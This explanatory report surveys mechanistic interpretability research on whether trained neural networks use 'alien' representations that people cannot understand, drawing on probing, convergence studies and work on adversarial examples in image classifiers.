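# Alien representations in trained neural networks, and whether people can understand them by inspection

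## What it means for a network to represent something, and for a representation to be alien

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, using examples. Engineers choose the network's layout, the examples and the scoring rule, but they don't choose the steps by which the trained network turns input into output, and they almost never know what those steps are. Interpretability research tries to discover them. Its mechanistic branch does this by studying the network's intermediate computations.

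Some researchers worry that some steps in a network's computation may rest on distinctions people do not make, so that someone could inspect the whole network and understand little of it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, refers to the "potentially alien cognition" of current models. "Alien" has several meanings here, and we need some vocabulary to separate them.

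### What a network computes and what training changes

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter. The strings were built from the letters a, b and c, and each began with a or b. Their network had up to several hundred units, but two are enough for a simplified version that can be worked through by hand. Let x be 1 if the first string begins with a and 0 if it begins with b, and let y be defined the same way for the second string.

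A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, perhaps adds a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The number it passes on is its activation. Here is one network that solves the task, with an output of 1 for "same" and 0 for "different":

- n1 = max(0, x − y)
- n2 = max(0, y − x)
- output = 1 − n1 − n2

And here is another:

- m1 = max(0, x + y)
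- m2 = max(0, x + y − 1)
- output = 1 − m1 + 2 × m2

| First letters | n1, n2 | Output of network A | m1, m2 | Output of network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0, 0 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 1, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| b, a | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| b, b | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Network A compares the two letters, roughly as a person would. Network B counts how many of the strings begin with "a", then applies a correction when the count reaches two. Both networks are right every time, so no one could tell them apart from their outputs alone.

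Training does not distinguish between them either. It starts from random weights and measures the error with a formula called the loss, often the square of the difference between the output and the right answer. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the weight from n1 to the output in network A starts at 0 instead of −1. On the pair a, b the network outputs 1 where the right answer is 0, so the loss is 1. The slope of the loss with respect to that weight is twice the error times the activation of n1, which is 2. A step of one tenth of the slope changes the weight to −0.2, the output to 0.8 and the loss to 0.64. Further steps move the weight towards −1.

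That calculation involves an error, an activation and a step size, with no term for comparing letters or for doing so in a way a person would recognise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Optimization pressure is the push training exerts on the weights towards whatever lowers the loss (or raises a reward), however the network does so internally. The random starting weights largely determine whether gradient descent ends near network A, near network B or somewhere else.

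### Neurons, directions and features

A layer's activations form a vector, so each input is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. In network A, the pair a, b lands at (1, 0) and the pair b, a at (0, 1). Neither neuron alone represents "the letters differ", because each is active for only half of the pairs that differ. The network represents this property in the sum n1 + n2, which measures how far the point lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). A feature is a single property that the network represents, often as a direction like this one.

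Yetman (2025) warns in *Representation in large language models* that machine-learning papers use "feature" sometimes for a property and sometimes for the pattern of activations that represents it. Barez and colleagues reserve "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret, although their definition of a concept allows for ones with no natural human description. Taken strictly, this would rule out alien features by definition, so it is more useful to let "feature" cover representations of any concept.

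Sometimes a single neuron corresponds to a property. The survey's example is a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and stays near zero otherwise. Changing its value shifts the output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated to a human observer. The superposition hypothesis offers one explanation, and sparse autoencoders are a tool for separating the things such a neuron responds to.

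Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a starting vector. Each layer then takes the current vectors and adds something to them. Its attention part moves information between positions in the text, and its other part, a block of neurons much like those above, processes the vector at each position separately. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, a running total called the residual stream. Nothing in the arithmetic singles out the residual stream's axes, so researchers looking for features in it look for directions rather than individual coordinates.

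### Why reading a property does not prove that the network uses it

We can add a third neuron to network A that takes the value 1 if either string contains the letter c and 0 otherwise, and connect it to the output with a weight of 0. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a network's activations. A probe for "contains c" would score 100 per cent on this network, even though the letter c has no effect on the network's answers.

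The same thing happens in networks that were not deliberately built to show it. When Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of their strings, so that it was unrelated to the right answer, a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this information, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason networks keep it.

They found the same with English. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and in one version of the training data every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe on their simplest model trained on this data identified tense correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 82.4 per cent for the same model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Much of the tense information came from word vectors trained earlier on other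 text. Without those vectors, both figures fell to about 61 per cent, which is still above chance and still the same whether or not the task had any use for tense.

To find out what a network uses, one has to change something. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see what they cause, and removing a component altogether is ablation. One version, amnesic probing, takes the direction w that a probe has found and subtracts from the activation vector h whatever part of it lies along w:

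h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In the three-neuron network, the probe for c finds the direction (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the activations' component along this direction sets the third activation to zero and changes no answer. For "the letters differ", the direction is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting that component changes the activations for the pair a, b from (1, 0, 0) to (0.5, −0.5, 0) and the output from 0 to 1. The network then answers "same" for every pair. A probe would detect both properties perfectly, but the network uses only the second to produce its answers.

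Patching copies activations from one run into another. Patching the activations for a, b into a run on the pair a, a makes the network answer "different" about two strings that begin alike. The internal state then misrepresents the input. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), something can represent a property only if it can also misrepresent it.

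If removing information from one place in a network doesn't change its behaviour, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the network doesn't use the information. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes three standards in use for what counts as a representation. The loosest standard says that an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. The middle standard requires the information to be useful, or in a form the system could use. The strictest requires that the system actually use it. For example, the brain of a rat looking for food in a maze may carry a detailed and easily readable record of the texture of the walls, but that record may make no difference to where the rat goes until it starts looking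 for a place to climb out.

To study alien representations, we should define a representation as an internal pattern that reliably tracks some regularity in the input and that later computation uses as information about that regularity. Computer scientists often use the loosest standard, which requires only that a pattern carry information about something. That standard is harmless for many purposes, but it is inadequate here because almost any large network carries traces of countless things that play no part in what it does. The philosopher Yetman observes that a street map carries information about the ink at the printing works, but does not represent the ink to someone using it to get across town. Someone could also use the map to soak up spilt milk, but that would not use its information about the streets.

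### Three kinds of alien representation

A representation has *known content in unfamiliar form* when it encodes something people have a concept for, but in a way they would not have guessed. Network B is a mild case. Sharkey and colleagues cite a stronger one, a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using trigonometric functions. Researchers recognised this method only in retrospect.

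A *new but learnable concept* is one that no human had but that people can acquire from examples or explanation. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses the phrase "alien, but learnable" for chess ideas that researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and taught to four top grandmasters.

A *distinction with no human counterpart* is one that the network uses but that no human concept adequately describes. The usual candidates are fine patterns in photographs that help an image classifier answer correctly but that people do not use.

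The boundary between human and alien concepts shifts as people learn new concepts. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that test, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. Similarly, a chess idea stops being alien once a grandmaster learns it.

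The claim that a distinction has no human counterpart is harder still to establish, because the evidence is always that people have tried to describe it and failed. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found that asking Google's small language model Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a larger Google model, Gemini, from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity, since people see no such connection. Yet once someone had noticed the effect, the ordinary phrase "short answer" described it well enough, so the concept was, as far as anyone can tell, a familiar one under a strange label.

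### Alien is not the same as large

A network can be too large for one person to read without containing any of the three kinds of alien representation. Suppose a million copies of network A were wired into one machine, each comparing its own pair of letters. A person could read any part of the machine in a few minutes but could not read all of it in a working life. More readers or faster tools would make it possible to read the whole machine.

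Small systems can also be hard to understand. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Hewitt and colleagues, in the paper on vocabulary, note that this map has not been enough to understand the animal in a meaningful way. They make the same point about neural networks. Anyone with the weights has the exact program and can print out every multiplication, but nobody regards the printout as an explanation.

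A part of a network counts as readable only if a person can say what it responds to and what it does next, well enough to predict its behaviour on inputs nobody has tried. A part that fails this test however long people study it may be alien. Large language models present both obstacles at once, so a failure to explain some behaviour does not by itself show which obstacle caused it.

### What "inspection" can mean

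The simplest way to inspect a network is to look at single units. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and looks for what they have in common. This is quick, and many of the best-known findings began this way, but people can easily see their own concepts in the data. Sharkey and colleagues report that the method yields plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. Freiesleben therefore argues that part of a network should be said to represent a concept only if it activates when the concept is present, and removing or altering it disrupts the concept's role in the network's predictions.

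Reverse engineering a network means breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. It is much easier, but less ambitious, to choose a concept in advance and search for it with a probe. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept they do not have, so a probe can find only familiar concepts. It may miss even those if the network encodes them in a way too unusual for a simple classifier to read. Probing therefore tends to make a network look more human than it is.

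Lastly, a person can read a translation made by a tool. Several recent systems train a language model to describe another model's activations in plain sentences. The person then inspects the tool's text, which may or may not describe the activations accurately. Barez and colleagues describe a common failure in which the tool reconstructs the original input from the activations and then guesses an explanation from that input, much as an outsider would. These translations are also limited to existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long enough description might be possible for any concept, but they doubt that people could think or talk with descriptions that long. They propose coining new words for concepts that machines have and people lack.

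## Why training might or might not produce human concepts

Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design the electronic circuit described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The circuit ran on a reconfigurable chip, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. It had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells, no clock and no components outside the chip. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat, so an engineer would see nothing on the chip to time them with.

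The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a configuration of all 100 cells. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played the resulting circuit ten half-second tones, and scored it only by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. Higher-scoring strings were more likely to become parents of the next 50, with some recombination and a few random changes. By generation 2,550 the best circuit was producing waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer", and after about 4,100 generations the best circuit did the task perfectly.

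Thompson tested which cells mattered by looking for the largest set he could hold at fixed values without harming performance, which amounts to ablation. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet fixing one of these badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also depended on its surroundings. A 60-watt bulb placed near the chip, or an open window on a cool evening, shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, and moving the best circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7 per cent.

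No engineer would design a circuit this way. Thompson explains that an engineer who let every piece of metal and silicon interact freely would have to solve the equations for all of them at once. Engineers therefore divide a system into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at higher levels. These rules make a design manageable for people, but the search did not follow them.

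Thompson's circuit came from evolutionary search rather than gradient descent, and it exploited physical effects that no wiring diagram records. A neural network has no such hidden effects, because its weights and the arithmetic that uses them are the whole program. The result is therefore not evidence of what gradient descent finds. It does show that selecting only for behaviour can produce something that works well and that nobody would have designed.

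### The loss leaves the mechanism open

Gradient descent has the same limitation as Thompson's search. The usual loss depends only on outputs, so it cannot distinguish networks A and B, which both compare first letters correctly. Every network also has a vast number of exact equivalents, which have different weights but compute the same function.

The simplest way to make an equivalent network is to reorder the neurons within a layer. If n1 and n2 in network A swap places along with their weights, the output stays the same. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings. Neurons of this kind can also be rescaled, since doubling everything that goes into a neuron and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

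A larger family appears wherever the next step only multiplies activations by weights and adds them up. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, describe it for a vector of activations h, the weights W that read it, and any invertible matrix V:

(W V⁻¹)(V h) = W h

The matrix V re-codes the activations, and the adjusted weights undo the re-coding exactly. In network A, we can replace n1 and n2 with their sum, s = n1 + n2, and their difference, d = n1 − n2. The output is then 1 − s, and s alone represents the property "the letters differ", which previously took two neurons. The same change of coordinates works in a transformer's residual stream, provided we account for the steps that rescale it, so the stream's axes have no special status.

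These equivalences do not make a network very alien. At worst, they put known content in an unfamiliar form. Reordered neurons are as readable as before, and re-coding stops only people who read coordinates one at a time, not those who look for directions.

Networks A and B differ more deeply, because no invertible re-coding turns one into the other. Network A has the same activations for the pairs a, a and b, b, so its activations don't show which letter the strings share. Network B has the same activations for a, b and b, a, so its activations don't show which string begins with a. An invertible re-coding can't map identical activations to different ones. Larger trained networks can differ this much too. For example, two networks can draw the same picture while one has far more fractured internal representations.

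### What chooses among the solutions

Because the loss alone does not determine which representations a network learns, the result also depends on other parts of the training procedure, including the starting weights, the architecture, any penalty added to the loss, and the optimizer, which is the rule that uses gradients to update the weights.

Shi and colleagues prove what determines the representation in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. All of its best solutions are re-codings of one another. Under an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the starting weights determine how the representation is stretched, and no amount of extra data makes two separately trained networks agree. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes the best solutions for a given set of training examples agree on the distance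 between the representations of any two inputs. Several of the theorem's predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

The choice of optimizer also matters in ordinary networks. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. They repeated this with three optimizers, always from the same starting weights. SGD and AdamW essentially treat each weight on its own, while Shampoo also accounts for how changing one weight alters the slope for others. The network trained with Shampoo packed its representations into fewer dimensions and forgot less of the earlier tasks.

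An optimizer can also favour networks in which most weights are close to zero. Pascanu and colleagues describe one that multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's size. Small weights then hardly change, and people can delete many of them after training with little loss of accuracy. The remaining network has fewer connections to trace, so these biases don't necessarily make networks harder to read, though none of them comes from the way people think.

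Pascanu and colleagues draw on an argument by the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths that human intelligence is shaped by biological limits that machines lack. People can hold little in mind and do little in parallel, so they divide a problem into sub-goals and combine the answers. Thompson's engineers worked in much the same way. Training a network from end to end on a fixed objective does little to encourage dividing the problem, especially if the best solution has no such parts.

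Their example is move 37, which observers described as alien when the Go program AlphaGo played it against the champion Lee Sedol. They argue that the move looked strange because AlphaGo optimised for winning and the move served no sub-goal that a person would have set. That is a reasonable guess, but a move is an output, so we cannot tell from its strangeness what the program represented when it chose it.

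### Why the world might supply the same concepts

Training allows alien solutions, but whether it produces them depends partly on the world the network learns about. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that this world leads very different learners towards the same concepts.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's post introducing a project to test the hypothesis, divides it into two claims. The first is that the physical world abstracts well, which means that what matters about a system from far away is much simpler than the system itself. A football contains a huge number of atoms, but its position, velocity and spin are nearly all anyone needs to predict where it will land. The second is that these summaries are "natural", meaning that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones, and that they are the concepts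 people typically use. Wentworth argues that something like the first claim must often be true for science to work as it does.

The second claim is harder to establish, because more than one summary can be useful. Physicists can calculate the football's flight from forces or from energies and get the right answer either way. For networks to learn human concepts, training must repeatedly produce the same summaries that people use, even though training procedures have little in common with human learning.

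Wentworth presents the hypothesis as an empirical claim, but direct tests of it have been slow to appear. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the programme, formally proves several of the programme's theoretical results but criticises its progress and methods. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on it.

Language models give a more direct reason to expect human concepts, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. A network predicts what people write about cheese, debt or jealousy better if it tracks the distinctions the writers were making. Further training then rewards it for following human instructions and matching human preferences. Even Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that models may have representations with no human counterpart, expect substantial overlap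 for this reason. But text also contains regularities that its writers never noticed. The paper's hypothetical example is a model that links a form of argument with a pattern of pronouns and a scattering of rare words, a connection nobody has a concept for.

### Whether networks converge

If the world or the data supplies the concepts, separately trained networks should develop similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

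They mainly measure resemblance by comparing neighbours. For each input, they list the k inputs with the closest activations in each network, then calculate what fraction the two lists share. Networks A and B always give the same outputs, but they score zero on this test with k = 1 because no input has the same nearest neighbour in both. The nearest neighbour of (a, a) is (b, b) in network A and one of the mixed pairs in network B. The nearest neighbour of (a, b) is one of the matching pairs in network A and (b, a) in network B.

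Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues then compared image models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled an image model's arrangement of the pictures. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. A score of 0.16 means the two models share between one and two of every ten neighbours. With ten neighbours and about a thousand pairs, as in the later replication, chance would give about 0.01.

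Huh and colleagues give three reasons for convergence. First, each additional task rules out some solutions. The letters task is so small that networks A and B can each discard some information. If a network also had to report which letter the strings share, and which string begins with "a" when they differ, neither network's activations would be enough. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best solution. Third, deep networks tend towards simple fits to the data, and Huh and colleagues suggest this tendency strengthens with size.

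They also offer a mathematical account of where networks might converge. Certain networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. In the ideal case, the similarity of their representations of a and b approaches, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If each picture and each sentence captured everything about the event behind it, this quantity would be the same for both, and so would the learned similarities. Colour gives some support to the idea. Representations built from which colours occur together in images, and others built from words in text, both roughly recover the layout of colours in human perception.

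Real pictures and sentences do not capture everything. Huh and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They add that narrow systems may take shortcuts detached from reality, and that researchers often try to build human-like AI, which could itself cause the resemblance. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions, at a human scale and with human interests, so agreement between the two may partly reflect their common source.

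Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, question how researchers measure similarity between representations. Some similarity scores compare the overall arrangement of the inputs, and these rise with the number of dimensions even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers. Larger models tend to have more layers, and therefore more pairs, so their best match improves by chance.

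Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model, so that pictures no longer go with their own captions, and recomputes the score many times. This gives a threshold τ that chance rarely exceeds. An observed score s, with a maximum of 1, then becomes

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a standard global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Models agreed increasingly on which inputs were close to which, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods, which they consider a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis and not a refutation.

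The correction has since been disputed. Shi and colleagues found that it can erase or reverse a real trend when applied to the best match across layers. The chance level of CKA depends on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses, and it can rise faster than the similarity score as models in a family get larger. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

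They also reply to a third study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, in which the overlap of neighbours fell sharply on much larger sets of pictures and captions. In a larger set, an input's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so models must agree on finer distinctions to score as well, which explains at least part of the drop. The only claim that looks fairly secure is therefore that strong models agree locally at a coarse scale.

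None of these measures involves an intervention. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that they cannot determine what a representation is about. If an internal state responds to horses and also to cows seen in the dark, correlation alone does not show whether it represents "horses" or "horses or cows in the dark". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The critique recommends studying what representations do in a task. Two networks might share neighbours because both carry the same information, even if only one uses it.

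### Agreement between machines and understanding by people

Even if models converged completely, people might not be able to understand the result, because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models might settle on the same distinction when people have no adequate concept for it. Convergence is good evidence that a representation is not an accident of one network's starting weights, but it is evidence of human concepts only when combined with a comparison with people, such as the one for colour. Huh and colleagues cite other comparisons in which networks' representations partly match brain activity, but networks that match only partly could still have representations that people lack.

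Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect a gap. They count any set of a layer's possible states as a property. In the usual idealisation, where activations vary continuously, a layer has infinitely many states, so Cantor's theorem implies that it has uncountably many properties. Descriptions in words, equations or code are finite strings of symbols, and there are only countably many of these, so almost all properties have no description.

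Real networks store activations with limited precision, so they have a finite number of properties, and one could in principle list the states that have each property. But the lists would be enormous. Two activations of 16 bits each have about 4.3 billion joint states, and so 2 to the power of 4.3 billion possible properties. Because there are far fewer short descriptions than properties, most of these properties would take roughly 4.3 billion bits to specify, or about half a gigabyte, even though each involves just two numbers.

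The mathematics is sound, but we can't infer anything from it about what trained networks use. Nearly all of these sets are arbitrary, and the same reasoning would apply to the temperature sensor in a thermostat. A stronger objection is that a real network has finitely many weights, each stored in finitely many bits, so any distinction it computes has a finite description, namely the part of the program that computes it. No such network could use a property that has no finite description. The remaining question is the practical one of whether a description is short and familiar enough for a person to grasp.

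Pierucci and colleagues distinguish possible properties from representations, and they acknowledge the main limitation when they write about the properties that trained models use: "their presence outside human semantic space is an empirical question". They also cite theorems showing that networks of suitable size can approximate very broad classes of functions. Those theorems don't require that people understand the result, but they also don't establish what training makes a network compute.

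Researchers have so far found mostly familiar concepts in trained networks, such as sentiment, place and refusal. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other life in a vast universe. Their explanation is that researchers mostly find what they look for. Many methods, including probing, begin with a concept the researcher has chosen. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers commonly judge its results by whether they can give them readable names, so representations that are hard to name tend to look like failures of the method.

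If researchers search mainly for familiar concepts, their published findings can't show that networks contain little else. The bias isn't evidence that alien representations exist, since such a search would return familiar concepts whether or not there were others to find. It also doesn't make the familiar findings illusory. Removing the direction for refusal from a model sharply reduces how often it refuses, which is hard to explain if researchers merely imagined the concept there. Pierucci and colleagues propose establishing that an internal structure is stable and has effects before anyone tries to name it.

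### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, has suggested that the answer may depend on how capable a network is. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, and Olah called the summary "pretty accurate". The idea takes the form of a curve that plots how easy a model is to understand against how capable it is.

The curve starts high because people can read the coefficients of a very simple model directly. It then falls because, Olah conjectures, somewhat stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As capacity grows, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises until the model reaches roughly human performance. Beyond that point the curve falls again because the concepts, though still crisp, become increasingly alien.

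Olah expected the last decline to be gradual. He called any answer about where the Go program AlphaGo Zero might lie on the curve "wild speculation", but guessed that it had abstractions human players lacked and hoped that people could understand them with effort. Further along the curve, abstractions would take more and more work to learn, but would still be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them. In this report's terms, new but learnable concepts would come first, and distinctions with no human counterpart would appear only at the far end, if at all.

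The evidence for the curve is thin. In a later discussion, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah explained that the curve dated from a talk in about 2017 and expressed a vague intuition. It rested on informal observations of image models. A model that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer, but adding one makes it very hard to understand. AlexNet, a much larger image classifier from 2012, has quite a few neurons that people can interpret, and the later InceptionV1 seems clearer still.

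Confused concepts are only one of the explanations Olah lists for that pattern. The small models may instead have memorised quirks of easy datasets, or may store more features in overlapping directions, or the pattern may be peculiar to vision. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubts that the first dip exists in language models, because single-layer transformers were easier to read than large ones. A reply in the same discussion cites *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a paper whose title casts doubt on the rising part of the curve.

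The second decline is even harder to test, partly because "human performance" is not a single point. According to the same discussion, GPT-3 was already superhuman in some respects but plainly weaker than people in others. Daniel Filan, reviewing evhub's post a year later, raised the problem that a network's concepts might be easy for people to understand but still very hard to recover from its weights. Human brains are full of concepts that humans understand, yet neuroscientists cannot identify them from the brain's wiring. Filan was also unconvinced that stronger image classifiers have more human concepts, since nobody had worked out in enough detail how the networks constructed them.

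## Image classifiers that rely on patterns people cannot see

The best-studied candidates for alien features come from image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Someone who has such a network's weights can change the pixels in a photograph of a dog by amounts too small to see, so that the network classifies it as a frog. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

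Finding an adversarial example takes much the same calculation as training, except that the attacker changes the pixels instead of the weights, to lower the loss for a wrong class. The standard method, projected gradient descent, changes the picture in steps and moves it back whenever a step takes it more than a set distance from the original. In CIFAR-10, a common image dataset, each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and a typical limit is a Euclidean distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the picture, alters each number by about 0.009.

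Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit real regularities in photographs, which classifiers learn because they help with classification. Before then, researchers tended to regard adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the high dimension of images or by chance fluctuations in the training data.

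### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function f that turns a picture x into a number, whether or not a network computes it. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, where E is the average over the data:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

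It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label when an adversary makes the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps on ordinary pictures, but an adversary can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

The difference is easy to calculate when f is a weighted sum of pixel values, w · x, plus a constant. The worst change of length ε lowers y · f(x) by ε‖w‖, so the feature's usefulness under attack is ρ − ε‖w‖. Suppose two such features each have a usefulness of 0.5, and ε is also 0.5. One measures overall brightness, which varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 5. Scaling it to a variance of 1 takes weights of length 0.2, so an attack lowers its usefulness by 0.1, to 0.4. The other measures a faint texture with a standard deviation of 0.1. Scaling it takes weights of length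 10, so an attack lowers its usefulness by 5, to −4.5.

The two features are equally good evidence on ordinary pictures, and the usual loss does not favor brightness over the texture. Adversarial training instead pushes the network toward brightness. It generates adversarial examples throughout training and trains the network to give them their true labels, which makes the network less likely to rely on the texture.

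### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain useful, non-robust features. They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10. They then perturbed every training picture so that this classifier assigned it to the next class in the list, and relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog but was now labelled "frog". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. In another version, they chose each picture's new class at random. They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into nine classes.

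| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Every label in the next-class set looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on it classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

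The test pictures contained no perturbations, so the new network must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs. The patterns that pushed the first classifier towards "frog" must be more common in real pictures of frogs than in other pictures. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the patterns the new network learned would not have helped it classify real photographs.

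With the next-class labels, the new network could have fitted its training data either by recognising the visible dog and answering "frog" or by detecting the invisible frog pattern. If it had learned the visible rule, it would have answered "frog" for ordinary dogs too, but only 16.2 per cent of its answers fitted that rule. Ilyas and colleagues then repeated the procedure with perturbations computed from an adversarially trained classifier, which relies much less on non-robust features. With these perturbations, 65.5 per cent of the answers fitted the visible rule and only 5.8 per cent were correct.

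These patterns therefore track a regularity in the input, and changing them changes a network's answers, so they meet most of the requirements for a representation. But the researchers changed the pictures rather than the network's activations, so the experiment doesn't show where or how a network represents the patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set with most of the non-robust features removed. For each original picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until both produced nearly the same activations in the layer just before the output of an adversarially trained network. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures was right 48.2 per cent of the time under attacks of size 0.25, compared with 4.5 per cent for one trained the same way on the original pictures. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on the training data.

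### What the replies established

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Each independently reimplemented the relabelling experiment, and it worked for both.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether the perturbations also contained faint traces of ordinary, visible features. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. After training on the random-label set, it scored 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so visible features could explain a fair part of that version's result. After training on the next-class set, it scored 6.8 per cent, which is below chance. The original result of 43.7 per cent for the next-class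 set is therefore more trustworthy, although it is lower.

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples carry no useful information. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran's attack avoids such clues by changing the picture so that it fools one network while ten others trained on the same task still classify it correctly. When the total size of the change was limited, only 1.7 per cent of these examples fooled a newly trained network in the same way, compared with 82.5 per cent for the standard attack. A network trained on these examples, each labelled as the class after its true one in the list, classified only 2.8 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly.

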